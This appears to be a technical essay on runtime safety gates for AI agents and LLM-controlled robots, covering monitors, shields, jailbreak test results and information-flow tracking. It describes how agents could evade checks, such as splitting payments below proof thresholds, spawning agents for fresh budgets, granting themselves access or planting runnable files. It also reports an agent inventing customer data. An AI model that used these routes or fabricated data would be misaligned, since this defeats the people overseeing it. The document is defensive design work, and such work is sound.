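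The backup doesn't always need a proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace it with run-time checks in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). As Hobbs and colleagues explain it, the backup proposes a complete path to a safe state, and the monitor checks that path. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last path that passed the check.

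The monitor is harder to leave out. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that it may have to make judgements under uncertainty, which can make it as hard to assure as the function it watches. This would happen in the warehouse if the monitor relied on a neural network to recognise people. A laser scanner that measures the distance to any object avoids the problem, but it would also make the machine stop for cardboard boxes.

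### Shields for controllers that learn

A robot that learns by trial and error can do harm both during its training and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes adding a component called a shield, which either gives the learner only safe actions to choose from or corrects its choice before it takes effect, but only if that choice is unsafe.

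The designer computes the shield in advance by treating safety as a game between the robot and its surroundings. A state is lost if the surroundings can force a violation from it whatever the robot does, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to a lost state. A car driving towards a cliff therefore has to slow down long before the edge. A shield allows an action if any safe continuation exists, while a Simplex monitor checks whether one particular backup could recover.

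The designer can use a coarse model of the surroundings, but it must include everything that might happen in them. If the model assumes that nobody enters aisle 4, the shield will allow full speed there. Simulations rarely test this weakness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), only the shielded agents always met the safety specification, even though they couldn't observe the full state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from the agent's simulated training world, a method that can't produce a model of a real warehouse.

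### Why the hardware interlock should stay

A builder who has proved the software correct may be tempted to spend less on physical protection. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, shows how dangerous that can be. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several died.

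An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. If an operator corrected the treatment type within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the correction and fire a beam far too strong for the selected treatment. The Therac-20's software contained the same fault, but its hardware protections kept the beam from firing, so the fault only blew fuses.

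A different fault caused the last accident. A one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped its check of the machine's position. Attempting a formal proof might have exposed both faults, but only if the engineers had specified the right property and modelled the timing and the counter's size. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis had apparently left out software.

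The warehouse robot should therefore keep a bumper or scanner that applies the brakes through its own wiring. It should share no sensor, software or network connection with the gate, so that one fault can't disable both. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the computer that runs the monitor freezes, the monitor can't switch to the backup controller.

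### Formal checks between a language model and a robot

The methods so far limit how a robot moves, while other systems check the instructions a language model gives it. One of these is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. RoboGuard starts from general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model applies the rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and writes the result in temporal logic. An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against those formulas and, if the plan breaks one, substitutes a plan that doesn't. The rule-writing model never receives the user's request, so an attacker can't use the request to manipulate it directly.

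The researchers tested seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, hitting a person and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They worded each in ten ways and tried them in three kinds of simulated environment, which gave 210 trials for each attack. In the strongest attacks, an automated program called RoboPAIR rewrote the request until the robot's model complied:

| Attack | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
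|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with full view of RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard allowed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 RoboPAIR requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. With so few trials, the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be about 8%.

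Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, which limits the damage a manipulated planner can do. The failures therefore came from the formulas, which a language model writes. For instance, the model overlooked that a hammer can be a weapon. In a separate test in simulated office buildings, preventing the model from reasoning step by step raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

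RoboGuard also works at the level of commands such as "go to region 7". The researchers acknowledge that its logic may not suit cases where the physics matters, so it wouldn't account for a wet floor that had doubled the braking distance. Such a command also doesn't specify the robot's route. *GARV* (2026) checks every route that a plan allows and returns either a certificate, valid relative to its model, or a route that breaks a rule. The warehouse needs this kind of check on the plan and a Simplex monitor on the movement.

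Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues tested a wider range of hazards in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026). In their system, SafeGate, a language model lists the possible hazards of a command, and fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or ask the user for more information. They compared it with RoboGuard and with SELP, which also checks plans against temporal logic. All three used GPT-4o:

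| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% |

RoboGuard's 39% is consistent with its earlier 2.3% because the tests differed. The first used attacks aimed at seven known behaviours, while this one used 100 unsafe commands covering many kinds of hazard. The researchers also wrote the benchmark themselves. SafeGate asked for more information on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, although asking was the correct response.

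These figures are little evidence about formal proof, because the benchmark covered only the stages before planning and so didn't test SafeGate's solver, which checks the finished plan. The researchers tested the later stages on a real robot but report no rates.

Other evidence is also thin. Dantas and colleagues cite one study of a household agent where run-time monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, but they note that such guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, finds that checks that only analyse a robot program, or only confirm that it runs, overstate how well it will work physically.

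### Safe to move, dangerous to deliver

A robot can carry a bottle across a building without touching anyone and hand it to a person who shouldn't drink what is in it. Obi and colleagues call this a consequential hazard: the robot performs the action correctly, but the result is dangerous. They tested ten such cases in simulation, along with ten in which important information was missing and ten in which harmless elements became dangerous when combined. RoboGuard authorised 28 of the 30 cases, and SafeGate authorised none. Since every case was hazardous, a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly.

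The stopping-distance proof has the same gap, because it shows only that the warehouse robot hits nothing on the way. The robot could still put bleach next to an acid cleaner or leave a crate across a fire exit. To prevent this, the builder has to specify the state after the delivery, including what the container holds, what stands nearby and who will receive it. The gate can then treat the delivery as a separate action with its own proof, and hold the container at the loading bay if nobody has confirmed its contents.

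Even the movement model may omit something important about the load. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a plan can pass verification while relying on outdated perception or missing assumptions about physical contact. When the robot brakes at 3 m/s², a tall stack of boxes might slide off and injure the person the backup was meant to protect. The builder should test emergency stops with the heaviest and tallest permitted loads. If a load falls, the robot has to brake more gently, which increases the clear distance it needs.

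## Handling actions the gate refuses

When the gate refuses a payment, the money stays in the account, but the supplier is still waiting and the office assistant still has a task to finish. The next step should depend on why the gate refused, because most refusals are not evidence that the action was dangerous.

### Four reasons for a refusal

The gate may refuse an action for several reasons. The action may violate the specification, like a payment that would exceed the daily cap. The verifier may run out of time. The world model may not cover the case, for example when an invoice is in yen and the ledger has no exchange rates. Or the action may be safe and provable, but the assistant fails to find the proof.

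The gate can often tell these cases apart by running a solver to search for a counterexample while the assistant looks for a proof. If the solver finds one, the action could violate the specification, given the facts the gate has. Better facts, such as an up-to-date spending total from the bank, sometimes resolve this. If the solver establishes that no counterexample exists, the gate can accept that result instead of a proof. If the solver also runs out of time, the gate has to keep holding the action.

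| Reason | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The action violates the specification | Return the broken rule so that the assistant can propose something else | Abandon the task; in an emergency, use the override |
| The verifier ran out of time | Allow more time, or check a long plan in shorter parts | A reversible substitute, then human approval |
| The world model doesn't cover the case | Ask a person for the missing fact and report the gap to the builder | A reversible substitute, or abandon the task |
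| The assistant found no proof | Return the step that failed and allow a few more attempts | Human approval |

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean and distinguishes errors from violations. If a fact is missing or malformed, the gate refuses the call instead of treating the fact as false. Otherwise a rule against paying disputed invoices could let a payment through because the gate couldn't read the "disputed" field. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also separates an explicit denial from a case that no rule covers, and lets the company choose the default for uncovered cases. For high-consequence actions, the default should be to refuse.

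On a set of customer-service tasks, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 1,613 broke the policy, 17 had badly formed arguments, and 72 ran into faults in the software that supplies the gate with facts. Only 252 of the policy violations came from a wrong argument value, which the agent could fix by editing the call. The rest needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval, or no call at all, so telling the agent to "try again" is the wrong response to most refusals.

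### The verifier tax

Blocking a dangerous action achieves less if the agent then fails or finds another dangerous route. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's written rules. The study tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model worked in three setups: alone, with a planning step and a general checker, and with a checker that also had the company's safety rules. Repeating each task three times per setup gave 2,970 runs. The checker was the same language model as the agent, not a theorem prover, and after three rejections in a row it let the action through.

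The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule:

| Model and tasks | Completed alone | Alone, no violation | Completed with safety checker | With checker, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
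| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The models did hardly any safe work without the checker, so these figures don't show that it prevented safe work. Many violations involved invented data. In one retail run without a checker, the customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the test system accepted this. The checker would probably have missed it too, because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer. Sah and colleagues propose closing this gap in the specification with a fixed check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result.

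Reported recovery rates after a block ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B in the simpler airline tasks to near zero in retail. Recovery means that the agent completed the task after at least one block, safely or not. The low rates partly reflect how weak the models were. Across both models, even runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with only rejections and 7.7% for runs with both rejections and tool errors. One of the near-zero retail results is also based on only three rejections.

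More retries would not have helped much. In 28 runs, the checker rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the model alone, though some of the increase came from the planning step rather than the checking.

Dantas and colleagues consider this the most important empirical finding in their review, but warn that it comes from a single study and needs independent replication. Sah and colleagues note that larger models might recover differently.

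### Results with stronger models

None of the studies below repeats the experiment, but several have tested stronger models on similar tasks with gates that apply fixed rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The models completed an average of 81.5% of airline tasks with the gate and 74.7% without it. The gain on retail tasks was smaller, from 86.3% to 87.4%. Where the gate had blocked at least one action, the success rate was higher than without the gate, by 31.1 percentage points on airline tasks and 8.3 points on retail tasks. But Gemini's success rate on airline tasks fell slightly with the gate, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

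*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also reports gains of up to 4.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains why refusing actions helps an agent finish its work. A forbidden change can corrupt the database in a way the agent never notices and can't repair, so blocking it keeps the task achievable.

In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a plan with branches, and a verifier checks the plan against the rules before any tool runs. A monitor then checks each call, and if it blocks one, the agent looks in the plan for another permitted path. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best of four alternatives.

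The absence of violations is less impressive because the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, and the researchers corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. Soteria also did worse on a third set of longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of them with Soteria. With no guard, it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation.

These results suggest that a refusal doesn't have to end the task if the model is capable and the rules are precise. However, they come from the gates' developers, and customer-service tasks usually offer a permitted alternative, while a payment to a supplier who isn't in the register may have none.

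### Repairing a refused action

Althoubi makes the most optimistic case for repair. He argues that a refusal only wastes a step, whereas a wrong edit that raises no error can spoil everything after it. His gate for file edits returns the reason for a refusal, such as two passages matching the text to be replaced, so the agent can quote a longer passage and try again. In 8,320 trials, the gate let through one edit to the wrong place. It was also cautious, correctly making 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive method.

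But he didn't measure whether a running agent makes the repair. The only real model output he tested was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid. He also assumes that the agent is mistaken, not malicious, and that nobody is trying to defeat the check.

Sankar and colleagues measured how often agents recover from a denial, using five Qwen models, most of them small. When the gate only denied an action, the agents went on to meet the missing requirement and carry out the action in 34 of 620 cases (5.5%). When the gate also returned the broken rule and a hint, they did so in 48 of 526 cases (9.1%). The explanation helped, but less than one might hope from Althoubi's argument.

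The gate can also search for a repair. In a separate test on recorded denials, LeanGuard looked for a small change to the call that kept the user's intention, then proved that the policy allowed the new version. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong argument value, in a median of two milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. For the office assistant, changing a mistyped account number to the one in the register might be an acceptable repair, but paying half an invoice to stay under the cap probably isn't, unless the user has agreed.

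Retries work better when the problem is a missing proof. Soteria allows eight attempts and returns the verifier's error messages after each failure. In one test with GPT-5.4-mini, 48.5% of plans passed on the first attempt and 95.6% passed within eight. These results depended on a library of smaller procedures that had already passed verification. Without the library, 38 of 60 plans passed. The builder can give the assistant a similar library, with proved procedures for paying an invoice or closing an account.

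Explanations are riskier if an attacker controls the assistant. If the gate reports that a supplier's account number changed 12 days ago and the rule requires 30, the attacker learns to wait another 18 days. The gate can name the missing evidence without revealing every threshold, and it can also count attempts for the same invoice across sessions. When the attempts run out, the action must stay blocked, unlike in Sah and colleagues' experiment.

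### Reversible substitutes

A retry takes seconds and keeps the guarantee. If the retry fails, the assistant may be able to do something less drastic that achieves most of what the user wanted. It can move a database to a holding area and schedule the deletion, prepare a payment that the bank won't send until somebody releases it, or hold an email in an outbox for an hour.

An action that replaces a refused one must also pass the gate. If the replacement is a delayed deletion, its specification could require that the data stay restorable for 14 days and that the assistant cannot shorten the wait or empty the holding area. These properties are often easier to prove than the claim that nobody needs the data.

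The default outcome when a wait ends matters as much as the wait's length. A held payment should expire unless somebody releases it, so that an oversight leaves the money where it is. A delayed deletion usually goes ahead unless somebody objects, which treats silence as consent. Althoubi points out that rollback can't help with an error nobody has observed. If the company reconciles its records once a week, a 48-hour wait may end before anyone looks. The gate should therefore notify the data's owner and, where storage is cheap, require confirmation before the final deletion.

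Some actions have no useful substitute. Holding a transfer doesn't help when a supplier demands payment before a deadline, and a robot carrying a load may have nowhere safe to wait. A refusal can also come too late. *Agents as Software* (2026) distinguishes mistakes that an agent can still correct from violations it can't undo, such as an email already sent. If the assistant cancels one supplier's order and the gate then refuses the replacement order, the company may have no supplier at all. Checking the whole plan before its first irreversible step, as Soteria does, reduces this risk.

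### What human approval adds

A person can use information that the world model lacks. She can phone the supplier, recognise an unusual request, or know that the "unused" database belongs to a colleague on leave. She can also take responsibility for a decision that no rule covers. But her approval is not a proof, so the guarantee changes from "every payment above the limit satisfies the specification" to "every payment above the limit satisfies the specification or somebody approved it". The second guarantee is much weaker, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

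The builder can preserve more of the guarantee by asking the person to confirm one fact rather than to judge the whole action. For the invoice in yen, a finance employee could confirm the exchange rate, while the gate still proves that the payee, order and converted amount are correct. The proof is then conditional, showing that the payment satisfies the specification if the employee's rate is right. If the verifier ran out of time, it may not be possible to split the action this way, and the employee then has to judge all of it.

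An approval should apply to one exact action and work only once, as under the European payment rules. LeanGuard enforces this, but its proof doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model simulated that step and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. A payment gate should use a separate approval screen and never accept the assistant's report that somebody approved the action.

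If no approver is available, the assistant has to abandon the task, explain why, and list any steps it has already taken. Abandonment is sometimes the correct result. In one of Sah and colleagues' runs, the checker blocked a refund that the airline's rules didn't allow, and the agent explained this and transferred the customer to a human, which the benchmark counted as a success. If abandonment is the only fallback, however, many legitimate tasks go unfinished. When Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with no way to approve changes, successful attacks through direct requests fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

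### An emergency override

Suppose the warehouse's refrigeration fails on a Saturday night, and the only available repair firm wants £14,000 in advance. The firm isn't in the supplier register, so the payment violates the specification and can't be proved compliant. Refusing it could cost the company far more than £14,000 in spoiled stock. For such cases, the company needs an emergency override, a recorded procedure that lets named people allow an unproved action.

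The company could name the finance director and the operations manager, each with a deputy, as approvers and require both to agree to an override. Nobody should approve their own request. The assistant can assemble the facts for the approvers but must have no access to their keys. The override should permit one payment of one amount to one account and expire after an hour. It should still pass through the gate, which enforces an absolute maximum and immediately notifies somebody outside the pair.

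The record should contain the request, the rule it broke, the reason it couldn't wait, and the names of those who approved it. Within two working days, someone who doesn't hold the override should check what happened and decide whether the rule or the decision to override it was at fault. If the gate itself fails, the assistant should have no way to bypass it, but the people who hold the override can make payments by hand through the bank, using credentials the assistant can't reach.

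The pattern of overrides shows where the specification or the tier boundary is badly drawn. Suppose 400 payments above the limit go out in a quarter, 30 of them by override. The breakdown of those 30 is more useful than the overall rate of 7.5%. If 24 are utility bills, which have no purchase order, and the reviews found all 24 genuine, the specification lacks a rule for utilities. The builder should write one, perhaps requiring a contract on file and an amount close to last year's. *Agents as Software* likewise treats repeated failures as a sign of an incomplete specification, but cautions that people must review any rule derived from them.

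The 24 genuine bills don't justify dropping the proof requirement for utilities. With so few cases, the true share of bad bills could still be about 12%. Leaving the rule unchanged is also dangerous, because holders who approve the same harmless bill every week may stop reading it.

A quarter with no overrides may also indicate a problem. The company should check whether staff made more payments by hand that quarter. If they did, they may have stopped giving the assistant any payment that the gate might refuse.

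## Catching harm made of many small steps

The gate requires no proof for actions in the unverified tier, so an agent can avoid proofs by keeping each action small. Bank customers have long avoided reporting rules in the same way. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, but someone with $95,000 can deposit $9,500 a day for ten days without any deposit reaching the limit.

If the gate requires a proof only for actions that could do at least T of harm, an agent can take *n* actions that each do slightly less, and the total harm approaches *n*T. Suppose the office assistant can make payments under £25 without a proof and makes 500 calls a day. If every call were a payment of £24.99, it would spend £12,495 a day, almost as much as the £14,000 invoice that needs a proof.

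US law counters split deposits in two ways. Banks must add up the cash they know one customer has paid in during a business day and report the total if it exceeds $10,000. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is also a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. A gate can add up an agent's payments in the same way, but it can't easily enforce a ban that depends on intent, because a £24.99 payment looks the same whether the agent is evading a limit or buying stationery.

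### Cumulative limits

A cumulative limit caps the total effect of many actions over a period. Let *h*(*a*) be the counted effect of action *a*, W the length of the period and C the cap. At time *t*, the gate allows another action without a proof only if:

Σ *h*(*a*) ≤ C, summed over all unproved actions since *t* − W, including the new one

If the sum would exceed C, the new action needs a proof, however small it is.

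The cap should apply to a moving period. With a cap of £100 per calendar day, the assistant could spend £100 at 23:59 and another £100 two minutes later. A moving 24-hour window prevents this but still allows £36,500 in a year, because a cap of C per window of length W allows up to ⌈L/W⌉ × C over a period of length L. Adding a second cap of £500 in any 30 days lowers the yearly maximum to £6,500.

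The builder should keep totals by effect rather than by tool, so that a supplier payment and an order for cloud servers count toward the same total. Refunds shouldn't reduce that total, or an agent could keep sending money out as long as some came back. Other effects need their own units, such as customer records read or emails sent to outsiders. Liu Yanglet and colleagues give the example of a database that permits five queries in a period, where six queries can each be authorised but together break the rule.

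It also matters whose actions the gate adds up:

| The cap applies to | What it contains | How harm can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | One agent stuck in a loop | Somebody starts more agents |
| Each user | All the agents of one employee | An attack reaches several employees' agents |
| Each payee | Many agents paying one fraudster | The fraudster uses many accounts |
| The whole company | Total spending, whoever causes it | Money leaves through an account outside the count |

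*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured what a limit on repeated use adds to other checks. The system turns the user's request into permissions that specify a tool, the allowed sources of its arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses. In a test on 285 unauthorised calls, checking only the tool let 254 through. Adding a check on the source of the arguments reduced this to 231, adding the stage reduced it to 118, and adding the limit on uses reduced it to 5. All 227 legitimate calls passed. The researchers had added attacks that reused an exhausted permission, so the size of the last improvement depends on their choice of cases. The result still shows that checking the tool, source and stage can miss a call that is wrong only because it is a repeat.

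### A thousand agents with €100 each

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and lets each spend €100 without a proof. Every agent can stay within its limit while the company loses €100,000. If the company is willing to risk only €5,000, the €5,000 cap has to be on the account that the agents share, at the point where the money leaves. (Knight Capital's position limit existed but wasn't connected to that point.)

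The cap per agent is still useful, because otherwise one faulty agent could use up the whole €5,000 and leave the other 999 unable to buy anything. The cap fails if agents can start other agents and each new one receives its own €100. The gate can prevent this by requiring an agent to fund any agent it starts from its own remaining budget. Surapani and colleagues describe the same principle for authority in general, saying that in a well-designed system it only shrinks as one agent delegates to another. They also name limits on combined effects as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

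A shared total needs a lock, as with the daily cap on concurrent payments, and 1,000 agents may have to queue for it. The company could instead run ten gates and give each €500 of the €5,000 cap. The gates then don't need a shared total, and the combined spending they approve can't exceed the cap. But one gate may refuse a €20 payment while another has €400 unused.

If the agents belong to 1,000 different companies, no company controls a shared account. Only a service that all the agents use, such as a bank or a stock exchange, could add up what they do.

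### Harm that doesn't add up

Money is easy to limit because two payments of £50 do as much harm as one of £100. Other harms arise only from particular combinations of actions. Suppose the assistant is allowed to report average salaries but not individual ones. It reports that a team of five earns £42,000 on average, then that the same team without its manager earns £38,000 on average. The totals are £210,000 and £152,000, so the manager earns the difference, £58,000. A cap of 100 reports a day wouldn't prevent this, because two reports are enough to work out the manager's salary.

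Some actions do no harm themselves but make later harm possible. The assistant might save a text file in a folder whose contents a nightly job runs as programs. Saving the file looks harmless, and the job may run it without going through the gate. Or the assistant might give itself access to the payroll folder. A gate that checks each read against the current permissions will then allow every payroll read.

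We can define such enabling actions more exactly. Let V(*s*) be the greatest loss that agents could cause from state *s* using only the actions already in the unverified tier. Suppose another action does direct harm *h* and changes the state to *s′*. Allowing it once without a proof raises the possible loss by up to:

*h* + V(*s′*) − V(*s*)

For a payment, nearly all of this is *h*. For the permission change, *h* is zero, but V might rise from £500 to £200,000, so the change needs a proof. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a real company, but the builder can approximate it by checking which unproved actions each effect on the list would make more dangerous. Besides the grants of authority already on that list, changes likely to raise V include edits to files that other programs execute and to the gate's own records.

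### What a monitor can enforce

How far a gate can go against such sequences depends partly on a theoretical limit. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that watch the steps of a single run and stop it before it breaks a policy. They include reference monitors, firewalls and a gate that checks tool calls as they arrive. He showed that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

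- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
- Every breach becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A cumulative limit is a safety property, and so is Schneider's example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce that rule, the monitor only has to record whether a file has been read.

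A rule that spending must be under the cap by the end of the month, after refunds, fails the second condition. The run might stop before the refund arrives, so the monitor has to block the overspending immediately, which enforces a stricter rule. A rule that every invoice must eventually be paid fails the third condition, because an unpaid invoice could always be paid later.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines the theory by separating actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. In the unverified tier, if the gate can only record file reads but can block emails, it can still enforce "no email after reading payroll". If the assistant's chat replies go straight to the user, the gate can't block them, so it has to block the payroll read instead.

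Information leakage fails the first condition. Suppose an outsider asks whether the company can sign a contract in March, and the assistant replies "no". The reply leaks a confidential merger plan if the assistant would have said "yes" had there been no plan. The record shows only the "no", not what the assistant would have said otherwise.

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider developed a theory of policies that depend on sets of runs. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and a system whose possible runs form the set S satisfies it if S ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it if S ∈ H. If S satisfies an ordinary property, so does every subset of S, but this is not always true of hyperproperties. They illustrate this with a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same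 whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret. Each of its runs could also have come from the first system, so no monitor watching a single run can tell the leaking system from the acceptable one.

A gate on the shared account can check the limit on 1,000 agents by treating their runs as one long run and adding up the payments, since all of those runs take place. It can't do this for leakage, because detecting leakage requires comparing a run with others that never happened.

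### Tracking where information came from

Schneider points out that a monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that excludes them. Banning every email after any file read would prevent leaks by email, but it would make the assistant barely usable. Information-flow tracking is meant to block fewer actions by labeling data and following the labels from one tool call to the next.

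*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that gives data two labels. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, the summary is too. A policy can then block an email to anyone not on the list of readers, or a payment that untrusted text has influenced. The labels also pass to whatever a tool writes, so the text file in the nightly folder would stay marked as untrusted, and the job could refuse to run it, provided the job checks labels.

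FIDES replaces restricted or untrusted text with a named variable so that the text doesn't taint everything the agent does. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. If the agent needs a fact from the text, it can ask a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates the two models more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CaMeLoT*, a privileged model writes the plan as a short program, using only the user's trusted request. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. An instruction hidden in an invoice can change a value but can't add a step to the plan.

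CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so rules about a whole run are hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the first call. Their software turns the plan into a finite model and searches every path through it, for instance to confirm that the plan eventually closes every security ticket it opens. Schneider's limit doesn't apply, because the checker examines every run the plan allows. The checker assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan, and it needs the plan before the work begins.

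Labels leave several gaps. FIDES stops secret data from being copied into a public message, but a secret can still influence which tool the agent calls, and an observer may learn something from that choice. Costa and colleagues accept this because closing the gap would block almost every public action after the agent reads a secret. The salary reports show another gap. If every manager may read each average, the rule for combining labels lets every manager read both, even though the two together reveal a salary.

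Small amounts of information from untrusted text can also add up. FIDES can allow a consequential action to depend on a yes-or-no answer from such text, since one answer conveys at most one bit. But 27 such answers can specify any eight-digit account number, so a gate that makes this exception needs a cumulative limit on bits as well as on money.

### What tracking costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without attacks, the agents completed these shares of tasks:

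| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and none against FIDES with them. They had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields the benchmark's attacks used, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. FIDES lost some tasks because the model had difficulty with variables. With o1, a stronger model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other losses are intentional, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. The office assistant has a similar problem with invoices, since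 an outsider writes them. It can often solve this by taking the account number from the supplier register and the amount from the purchase order.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL hinders an agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable. Li and colleagues, who compared it with their own competing system, report that it lowered task completion by 23.2% with the model Qwen3-max, though it is unclear whether they mean percentage points. In a sample of 200 cases, a task took 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, 10.3 with ToolFence and 6.3 with no defence. On a set of 17 desktop tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL raised output tokens from 13,120 to 456,105, although repeated attempts may explain some of the increase.

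Neither CaMeL nor ToolFence reliably stops attacks spread over many steps. In tests by Li and colleagues, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against either system. They also tested AgentLAB, a benchmark in which the attacker splits instructions across several records that the agent encounters during a long task. With Llama 3.3 70B, 82.1% of these attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 40.2% against CaMeL and 38.3% against ToolFence. Each record can make the next step look like a normal part of the task, and ToolFence's reviewing model sometimes granted overly broad permissions.

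With newer models, fewer tasks fail because of tracking, at least when the labels are good. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied tracking to agents that use a web browser. The researchers built 28 linked websites and tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, and no attack succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text.

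These results depend on website operators labelling each part of a page, for example to separate a shop's own text from customer reviews. SPIDES also requested an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed that the user would always recognise an unsafe request. In Anthropic's experiment, however, testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

### What the gate must record about unproved actions

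A proof about one action can depend on many earlier actions that needed no proof. If the gate has no record that the assistant read the payroll file, it can "prove" that the next email contains nothing confidential. Actions in the unverified tier therefore still have to pass through the gate, which needs to record at least the following:

| Later decision | What the gate needs to know |
|---|---|
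| Is this payment within the cumulative limit? | The amount, time and account of earlier unproved payments |
| May this email leave the company? | Which restricted sources influenced its text |
| May the nightly job run this file? | Whether untrusted data influenced its contents |
| Would this report reveal a salary? | Which groups earlier reports covered, and who received them |
| How much may this new agent spend? | Which agent started it, and what that agent had left |

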